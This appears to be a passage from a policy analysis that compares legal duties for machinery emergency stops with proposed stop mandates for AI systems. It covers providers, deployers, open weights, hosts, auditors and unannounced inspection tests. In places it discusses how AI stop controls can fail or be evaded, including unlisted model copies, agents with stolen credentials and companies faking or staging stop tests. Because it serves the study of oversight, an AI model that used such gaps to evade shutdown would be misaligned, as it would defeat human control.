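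If the press's instructions are digital, the buyer must be able to download them so that staff can still read them during a breakdown. The manufacturer is responsible if the instructions omit a necessary test of the button, and the employer is responsible if the operators never see them. Employers must also warn people who work near the press about its dangers, even if they never use it. This is particularly useful for an emergency stop, since a colleague may be the only person able to reach the button.

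Next, a company called an integrator connects the press to a conveyor that feeds in steel and a robot that lifts out the brackets. Linked machines that work as a whole count as one machine, so the European Commission's guide to the 2006 Machinery Directive treats the integrator as the manufacturer of the line. The integrator must assess the hazards where the machines meet and sign a declaration that the line complies with the directive. If someone stops the press and the robot then hits them, the integrator is responsible.

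According to HSE's *In situ manufacture or assembly of work equipment and plant*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the integrator is not responsible for the design of the individual machines if it has checked them. Each must have come with a declaration, proper markings and adequate instructions, and have no obvious defects, such as a missing guard. A hidden fault in the press's own stop circuit therefore remains the press maker's responsibility.

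It may be unclear who the integrator is. HSE's *Are you an installer of equipment* explains that this depends on the contract and possibly on who has primary control of the installation. A factory that designs its own line and hires a contractor only to assemble it could be the manufacturer. If the line's safety depends on how it was installed, the employer must also have it inspected before its first use.

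Once the line is running, the factory might test the stop button monthly. Neither the Directive nor PUWER sets that interval, so the factory would choose it or take it from the manufacturer's instructions. PUWER does set intervals for other checks on mechanical presses. A competent person must thoroughly examine the press at least every six months, or every twelve if it has only fixed guards. Someone appointed in writing must also test the guards and protective devices within the first four hours of each shift and sign a certificate.

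According to HSE's *Procedures for daily inspection and testing of mechanical power presses* (2003), staff should switch off a press that fails a check, isolate it from its power sources and leave it off until it is fixed. The leaflet's checks cover guards and light curtains but not the emergency stop button. This fits the button's role as a backup, but a dead button can go unnoticed between tests. A button that fails at a random time stays dead for about two weeks on average if it is tested monthly, and for about three months if it is tested only at the six-monthly examination. If a manager finds the button dead and keeps the press running, the employer becomes responsible even if a design mistake caused the fault, though the manufacturer is still responsible for the mistake.

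Finally, the factory replaces the conveyor with a faster one. Under the Directive, equipment that can deteriorate dangerously needs a special inspection after a modification, an accident or a long period out of use. The Commission's guide requires no new assessment of the parts the change does not affect. If the new conveyor substantially changes how the line works or how safe it is, the whole line may count as new, and whoever made the change takes on the manufacturer's duties. Either way, the employer remains responsible for the safety of the line in use.

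### Providers, deployers and developers

The EU AI Act divides the duties for high-risk systems in a similar way. Under Article 14, the provider must build in oversight measures, including the stop, or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

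| Task | Machinery | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the stop | Manufacturer | Provider | Company offering the system |
| Put trained people in charge | Employer | Deployer | No explicit duty |
| Test the stop during use | Employer, where appropriate | No explicit duty in Article 14 or 26 | No duty in the bill itself |
| Stop using a dangerous system | Employer | Deployer | The company, sometimes under a government order |

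If a recruiter presses stop and the hiring tool keeps rejecting applicants because the stop was badly designed, the provider is responsible. If the recruiter noticed a problem but needed a director's permission to press stop, the deployer is responsible, because it put someone without authority in charge.

The missing test is a weakness in the AI Act, because a deployer could train its staff well and discover only in an emergency that a software update had disconnected the stop. The Act also has a training duty that applies beyond high-risk systems, but under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, providers and deployers must only support their staff's "AI literacy", without having to guarantee any particular level of it. The Work Equipment Directive, by contrast, requires "adequate training".

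In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act and Senator Kennedy's bill focus on the maker. Inspecting a few developers is easier than inspecting every business that uses AI, and only the developer can withdraw a hosted model from everyone. But a developer may be unable to cancel the bank password a customer gave its agent. Most organisations in the Kiteworks survey had no tested way to stop an active agent, which suggests that customers need duties as well.

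### Who takes the employer's place

When a company uses an invoice agent through a cloud service, it shares the employer's role with the cloud provider. The company chooses the agent, decides which accounts it can access and trains the staff who watch it. The provider maintains and updates the model on servers that the company cannot inspect.

PUWER's phrase "to the extent of his control" suits this arrangement well. The provider would have to test that it can cut off the model, and the customer that it can revoke the agent's access to the bank. The provider would be responsible if the agent kept paying invoices because the provider's service failed to act on a stop command, and the customer would be responsible if the agent used a password that the customer had forgotten to cancel. PUWER's exemption for sellers would not fit a cloud provider, which keeps control of the model after the customer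 starts paying.

Inspection after a modification is harder to arrange. A factory usually knows when someone has changed its press, but a cloud provider can replace a model without the customer noticing. If a stop mandate required customers to test their own stops, it would also have to make providers announce relevant changes in advance.

A company that builds another developer's model into its product resembles the integrator. The model resembles an industrial robot, which the Commission's guide usually treats as "partly completed machinery" because it has no specific application until someone builds it into a larger machine. The 2006 Directive did not require the makers of such machinery to meet the essential requirements, only to declare which ones they had met. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require partly completed machinery to meet all the relevant ones. A similar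 rule for AI could require model developers to supply the controls that a product maker cannot add later, such as a way to cancel requests already in progress.

The AI Act partly does this through contracts. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of the model inside it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. But if a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider can avoid the separate duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system in that way. The new provider might then have to design a stop without knowing how the system tends to fail. It would also be in a weaker position than the press line's integrator, who can rely on the press maker's declaration that the press meets the machinery requirements.

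The Work Equipment Directive protects people at work, so the duties it places on employers don't cover consumers, and the AI Act does not count someone who uses AI for personal purposes as a deployer. For consumers, machinery law relies on the manufacturer, who must supply essential safety information on paper if non-professionals are likely to use the machine. The provider of a travel-booking agent should likewise assume that its users will never test the stop or read the instructions. It could make the stop button obvious, test it remotely and set a default spending limit for the agent.

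Some consumers will build their own agents from a model, a free program and their bank login. Under HSE's guidance on powered gates, adding a motor to an existing gate creates a new machine, and an owner who does the work themselves counts as its manufacturer. A similar rule for agents would make clear who is responsible, but most people who connect an agent to their bank account would probably not realise that they had become a manufacturer.

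### Openly released weights

A manufacturer can recall a dangerous press. Each press is marked with its model and usually a serial number, and a factory that sends its press back no longer has it. A developer that publishes an AI model's weights can remove them from its own website, but it may not know who already has a copy, and other sites may still offer them.

A company that runs a copy of a model on its own servers can stop that copy more completely than a cloud customer can, because it controls the chips, the weights and the agent's tools. A hospital may also prefer a model that no outside provider can switch off during a night shift. But no operator can stop anyone else's copy. If 5,000 organisations run a flawed model and 95% of them shut it down within a day of a public warning, 250 copies keep running. That would help a lot if the model only makes careless mistakes, but not much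 if one of the 250 belongs to a criminal group that uses the model to break into networks.

Lawmakers could put the stop duty on hosts, the companies that rent out computing power, as California's SB 1047 would have done for large clusters. A host can cut off a model without the developer's help, and it can act against a customer who refuses to stop. But hosts often do not know what their customers are running, and finding out could mean inspecting confidential work. A host that cuts off a whole account also stops everything else the customer runs there. Smaller models can run on an ordinary home computer, without a host.

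Another option is to make each operator responsible for its own copy of the model, as an employer is for its press. This would work reasonably well for businesses that want to obey the law. The AI Act already takes this approach for high-risk uses, since a company that builds a hiring tool on published weights is the tool's provider and must build in the stop. The Act's rule on written agreements also applies to openly released general-purpose models, although it exempts other open-source components. It is unclear how a developer would make such agreements with thousands of strangers, though standard terms published with the weights might be enough. The main objection to operators' duties is that the people most likely to cause deliberate harm would ignore them.

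The remaining option is to act before release, while the developer still holds every copy. The developer would have to show that the model could not cause severe harm even if nobody could stop it. A developer that could not show this would have to remove the dangerous abilities or offer the model only as a hosted service. However, testers cannot foresee every tool that users will connect, and users can retrain a published model to undo its safeguards. If the tests missed a danger, the developer could not recall the copies already published. Strict tests would also keep useful models from hospitals and researchers who need to run them privately, and a developer in another country might publish a similar model anyway.

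For models that could cause severe harm, the duty before release matters most, because no duty imposed after release can cover every copy. For weaker models, it would probably be enough to require businesses to keep a tested stop for any agent that can move money or change important records. Hosts could then act against operators who refuse to use their stops.

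## How stop requirements are enforced

Most machines reach the EU market without anyone outside the manufacturer having tested the emergency stop. The manufacturer assesses the machine, declares that it meets the law and attaches the CE mark. Authorities usually check a machine only after it is on the market, if at all.

### From declaration to recall

The Machinery Regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, and workplace law give several people a chance to find a faulty stop. For the parcel conveyor, the steps are:

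| Step | Who acts | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Manufacturer | The whole design, including the stop |
| Third-party assessment | Notified body | Nothing, unless the conveyor has a learned safety function |
| Sale | Distributor | The CE mark, the declaration and the instructions |
| Market surveillance | National authority | Whatever it chooses to examine, if it picks this conveyor |
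| Use | Workplace inspector | Whether the employer keeps the conveyor safe |

The manufacturer takes responsibility for the machine's compliance by drawing up the declaration of conformity. The distributor mostly checks paperwork and could complete all its checks without switching the conveyor on. Emergency stop buttons sold separately are not among the high-risk categories in Annex I either, so their makers can also declare conformity themselves.

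Some products face a stricter check. The Danish Technological Institute's *The new Machinery Regulation requires EU type examination of all vehicle lifts* warns repair shops that all new vehicle lifts will need this examination from January 2027. The notified body that carries it out may not design, sell or consult on such lifts. The pay of its managers and assessors may not depend on how many assessments they complete or on the results. If the body refuses a certificate, it must inform other notified bodies that assess similar products, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to take a rejected design elsewhere. The manufacturer still chooses the body and pays its fees.

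If a surveillance authority has good reason to think a machine is dangerous, it must evaluate the machine. If the machine does not meet the requirements, the authority requires the company to correct the fault within a reasonable time. If the company does not, the authority must ensure that the machine is restricted, banned, withdrawn or recalled, and tell the public. A withdrawal stops unsold machines from reaching buyers, while a recall brings back machines that users already have. The authority can also act against a machine that meets every requirement but is still dangerous.

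Machinery ADCO, the group through which national authorities coordinate their work, published the *Guide to Good Practice on Market Surveillance Intervention with Machinery* (2014), which recommends seeking voluntary compliance in most cases and taking compulsory action where necessary. Ireland's *European Communities (Machinery) Regulations 2008*, for example, allow officials to issue a prohibition notice, go to the High Court if a company ignores it, and prosecute.

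A correction often means a repair at the customer's site. In Britain, which now runs its own system, one *Product Safety Report* concerns a Dutch machine for stitching roman blinds that could trap its operator. The manufacturer agreed to supply a light beam and fixed guards for existing machines and to fit them to new ones. In another case, BendPak offered replacement parts for its older vehicle lifts and withdrew affected newer ones from the British market. Neither case was about an emergency stop, but a faulty stop would need the same kind of repair in each factory.

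A company that hosts an AI model could repair the model's stop function for every customer with one update, so regulators could set much shorter deadlines for corrections than they do for machines. However, one bad update could also disable the stop function for every customer.

### What surveillance records contain

Authorities share warnings about dangerous products through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system. Safety Gate's *Alert number SR/04075/25* (2025) concerns a two-column car lift offered on eBay. Germany reported that the lift's strength and safety devices were insufficient and that a vehicle of up to 4.5 tonnes could fall. The risk description doesn't specify which safety devices, so a search for "emergency stop" would miss this alert even if the stop was one of the faults. A count of emergency stop faults based on that search would probably be too low.

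National authorities also test products together. PROSAFE's *Joint Market Surveillance Action 2011 Testing of Lawnmowers Completed* (2014) reports that two-thirds of 25 lawnmowers failed the safety requirements. If 17 failed and the authorities had picked all 25 at random, the failure rate across the market would probably be between 48% and 83%. But authorities often pick products they already suspect, which would make the market look worse than it is.

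Joint actions have also covered chainsaws and vehicle lifts (European Commission, *Final report*, 2018). Ireland's Health and Safety Authority took part in later projects on scissor lifts, small handheld circular saws and bench saws. The law does not require emergency stops on the handheld tools, so their results provide no evidence about emergency stops. Results for scissor lifts and bench saws would be more informative if the authorities published the emergency stop results separately from the overall results.

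CEMATEX (2026), which represents European makers of textile machinery, surveyed producers about machines that break the rules. The producers reported badly implemented emergency stops, missing covers and unsafe access, and named China, Türkiye and India as the main origins of these machines. They compete with the importers they criticise, so the survey is better evidence that such faults exist than of how common they are.

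CEMATEX also estimates that proper safety measures easily add 10% to 30% to the cost of production. On a machine that costs €100,000 to build without them, a dishonest maker would save at least €10,000. If the chance of detection were 1%, the maker would still come out ahead unless detection cost it more than

€10,000 / 0.01 = €1 million per machine

A red stop button costs far less than €10,000, so leaving out the stop saves less than leaving out the guards. An AI provider could save much more by leaving out a stop, because a reliable one may require a complete list of running copies, separate servers and staff on call at night.

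The number of alerts is a poor measure of compliance because it depends on how many machines inspectors examine. Suppose one country examines 1,000 machines and finds 20 with faulty stops, while another examines 50 and finds 10. The first country reports twice as many faults, but its fault rate is 2%, compared with 20% in the second. A country that examines no machines will report no faults. Comparing countries requires knowing how many stops inspectors tested and how they chose the machines.

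Authorities may not check compliance thoroughly. At a meeting in April 2026, the European Commission described market surveillance authorities as "under-resourced" and said the current rules fail to keep unlawful products off the market. It planned to propose a revision later that year.

### The accident data due in July 2025

The Machinery Regulation includes a way to tighten the rules when self-declaration does not work, though the Commission needs data to use it. The Commission must put a category of machine on the list that requires third-party assessment if the category presents a serious risk, its makers keep misapplying the standards, and surveillance has not brought major improvements.

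By 20 July 2025, Member States had to send the Commission information on accidents, close calls and defects found by surveillance authorities, and they must do so again every five years. The duty covers the machinery categories in Annex I and any others a Member State is concerned about. A Member State with nothing to report must confirm this, so that the Commission knows it hasn't simply failed to respond.

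Nine Member States had still sent no data in November 2025, according to CECE's *Key takeaways from the November 2025 MEG meeting*, a construction equipment industry summary. The consultants analysing the data that did arrive told the April meeting that the national data were inconsistent and lacked detail, and that countries reported in different ways. The consultants filled gaps with other European statistics, but could not use the European Injury Database because its structure was incompatible.

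Manufacturers and governments wanted to know whether the machine had caused each accident. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* notes that EU-level data are of limited use in separating design faults from misuse. According to the minutes in the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the Commission had one year after the deadline to analyse the data and propose changes. In April 2026, the Commission expected to present the study's report at the group's next meeting, provisionally scheduled for 22 October.

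Even complete data would reveal little about emergency stops, because Annex I covers neither ordinary conveyors nor stop buttons. Thirty years after the first stop requirements, the EU therefore has no established figure for how many of its machines have a working stop. To get such a figure for AI, legislators would have to require companies to record stop tests in a common format from the start.

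### Prosecutions after accidents

Workplace inspectors see machines after years of use. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) can order an employer to make improvements and can prosecute. The cases described in its press releases seldom involve the emergency stop button alone.

In January 2025, a worker in Telford was cleaning a laminator when a rag caught between two rollers and pulled the worker's hand in up to the wrist. HSE reports that a colleague hit the emergency stop immediately and the worker was able to free the hand, but had already suffered serious injuries. Accident statistics would record the injury but not the fact that the stop worked.

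HSE's *Tyre firm fined after worker dragged into machine* describes a 2021 accident in Essex, in which a tyre buffing machine was freewheeling to a halt when its blades caught a worker's T-shirt and dragged him in. The company was later fined £54,000. An emergency stop that only cut the power would presumably have left the blades coasting too. An inspector who checks that the motor switches off, but not how long the blades keep turning, could miss this danger.

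In October 2024, a supervisor at a fish processing plant in Shetland went to clear a blockage in a machine. The safety gate was hard to open, so he removed a panel and climbed in. As he walked along the stationary conveyor, he triggered a sensor that restarted the machine, which broke several of his bones and collapsed both lungs. The company was fined £451,500, according to HSE's *Six-figure fine for fish processing company after supervisor suffered life-threatening injuries*. Testing the emergency stop button during an inspection might have revealed nothing wrong, because the problem was the restart.

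A count of convictions under the emergency stop rule can also miss cases in which the stop was faulty, because the company may have been charged under a different rule. In HSE's *Glasgow company fined £129,000 after worker lost fingers in machinery incident*, the company pleaded guilty to breaking the British rule on access to dangerous parts, which is separate from the rule on emergency stops.

Inspection doesn't always change how a company behaves. HSE's *Napkins manufacturer fined after worker’s hand trapped in machinery* reports that the company had faced enforcement over guards on other machines in 2010, 2014, 2019 and 2021 before a worker's hand got trapped in print rollers that had no interlocked guard. An AI regulator that orders a company to repair the stop on one product should therefore test the company's other products.

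These cases cannot show how common each failure is, because HSE prosecutes only some of the companies involved in accidents.

### What an inspector could test on an AI system

No authority in the EU or the United States has yet had an AI stop duty to enforce, so regulators have time to decide what an inspection would involve. The pass marks below are examples, because no standard sets any.

| Test | Method | Possible pass mark |
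|---|---|---|
| Stop one agent | Start a harmless test agent, order a stop and time its last action | 30 seconds, and no restart within a day |
| Notice and decide | Stage an incident that the monitoring should catch | A pause within one hour |
| Find every copy | Ask a separate team to start test copies in unlikely places | All of them found within a day |
| Stop a whole model | Use the emergency procedure on a model that is due for retirement | Every listed copy off within two hours |

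The one-hour mark for noticing and deciding matches the rule OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face break-in. The test of a whole model avoids the main objection to full rehearsals because providers regularly retire old models, and a sudden shutdown does little harm once customers have moved to a newer one.

The inspector can also use hidden test copies to estimate what the company would miss in a real emergency. If the inspector's team hides 20 copies and the staff find 18, the staff would probably also miss about a tenth of the copies they had forgotten, if those are equally hard to find. OpenAI missed one version of its research model for six days in July, and such a test might have exposed the gap in its records.

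Single-agent tests are inexpensive enough to run every week and after each major update. By the same calculation used for the conveyor's hand detector, 59 consecutive tests without a failure would make the inspector 95% confident that the stop works more than 95% of the time under those conditions. At one test a week, this takes about 14 months. Showing a success rate above 99% with the same confidence takes 299 tests without a failure, which a program could run in a day. The tests should vary, since 299 repetitions with the same obedient agent would provide little evidence of whether the stop works on an agent with stolen passwords.

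### Auditors who need the companies they audit

California has begun to build a system of outside checks. In 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Random Length News reports that he later ordered agencies to fast-track both laws. CalMatters points out that neither law requires companies to use the auditors.

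The state's November recommendations would require independent testing and let the state revoke the licences of auditors that lack independence or technical skill. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them.

The rule on pay for notified bodies would only partly solve this problem. It stops an assessor from earning a bonus for each pass, but the assessor's employer can still lose a client by failing the client's product. One recommendation is that state officials consider assigning auditors to companies. An auditor could then report a failed stop without worrying about the next contract. However, officials might have little choice of auditor, because few organisations have the skill to test the largest models. An assigned auditor would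 also still need a legal right of access to the company's systems.

Another recommendation is to fund a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. The surcharge would make each audit more expensive, which would give companies a small extra reason to order as few tests as possible unless the state sets a minimum number and depth.

California's current law requires companies to report incidents only when they involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has become real, so a company whose stop failed during a harmless incident might not have to tell anyone. Machinery law is better, at least on paper, because the data that Member States must send the Commission include serious close calls. The November recommendations would widen incident reporting and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, some of whom might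 know that a company had faked a successful stop test.

In the same week, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it liable for cyberattacks by its agents. Like an HSE prosecution, the lawsuit comes after the harm. California has no stop mandate, but a court might still examine how the company responded to early warnings. If the state won, other developers would have a financial reason to stop dangerous agents sooner. But a lawsuit is a slow way to discover that a stop doesn't work, and it offers little protection against a company that cannot pay for the damage.

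### Telling a working stop from a documented one

A provider can prepare for an announced test by putting its best engineers on duty and checking the shutdown program the night before, so the result shows only how well the stop works under favorable conditions. OpenAI's staff took hours to begin ending the test runs in July 2026, and they would probably have been much faster in a scheduled exercise. Inspectors should therefore test without warning, including at night and on holidays. They could tell one senior manager in advance, who could prevent staff from shutting down a service that customers need.

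The inspector should start the clock when the staged danger begins, not when someone gives the stop command. Otherwise a company could report a stopping time of 20 seconds even if its staff took a day to notice the problem. The inspector should take the end time from the gateway's records or from the targeted system, for example a dummy server that logs the agent's last action.

Publishing failures would let customers compare providers. Safety Gate already names the brand and model of a dangerous car lift, and HSE names the companies it prosecutes. A notice about a failed AI stop could give the product, the measured time, the pass mark and the date of the repair. The provider could reasonably object that the notice would reveal the weakness to attackers. A regulator could withhold the details until the provider fixes the fault or a deadline passes, whichever comes first.

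Publication could also discourage testing, since a company that never tests has no failures to publish. The regulator should set the number of tests and publish that number with the results. Readers could then see that two failures in 300 unannounced tests are better evidence of a reliable stop than one successful rehearsal.
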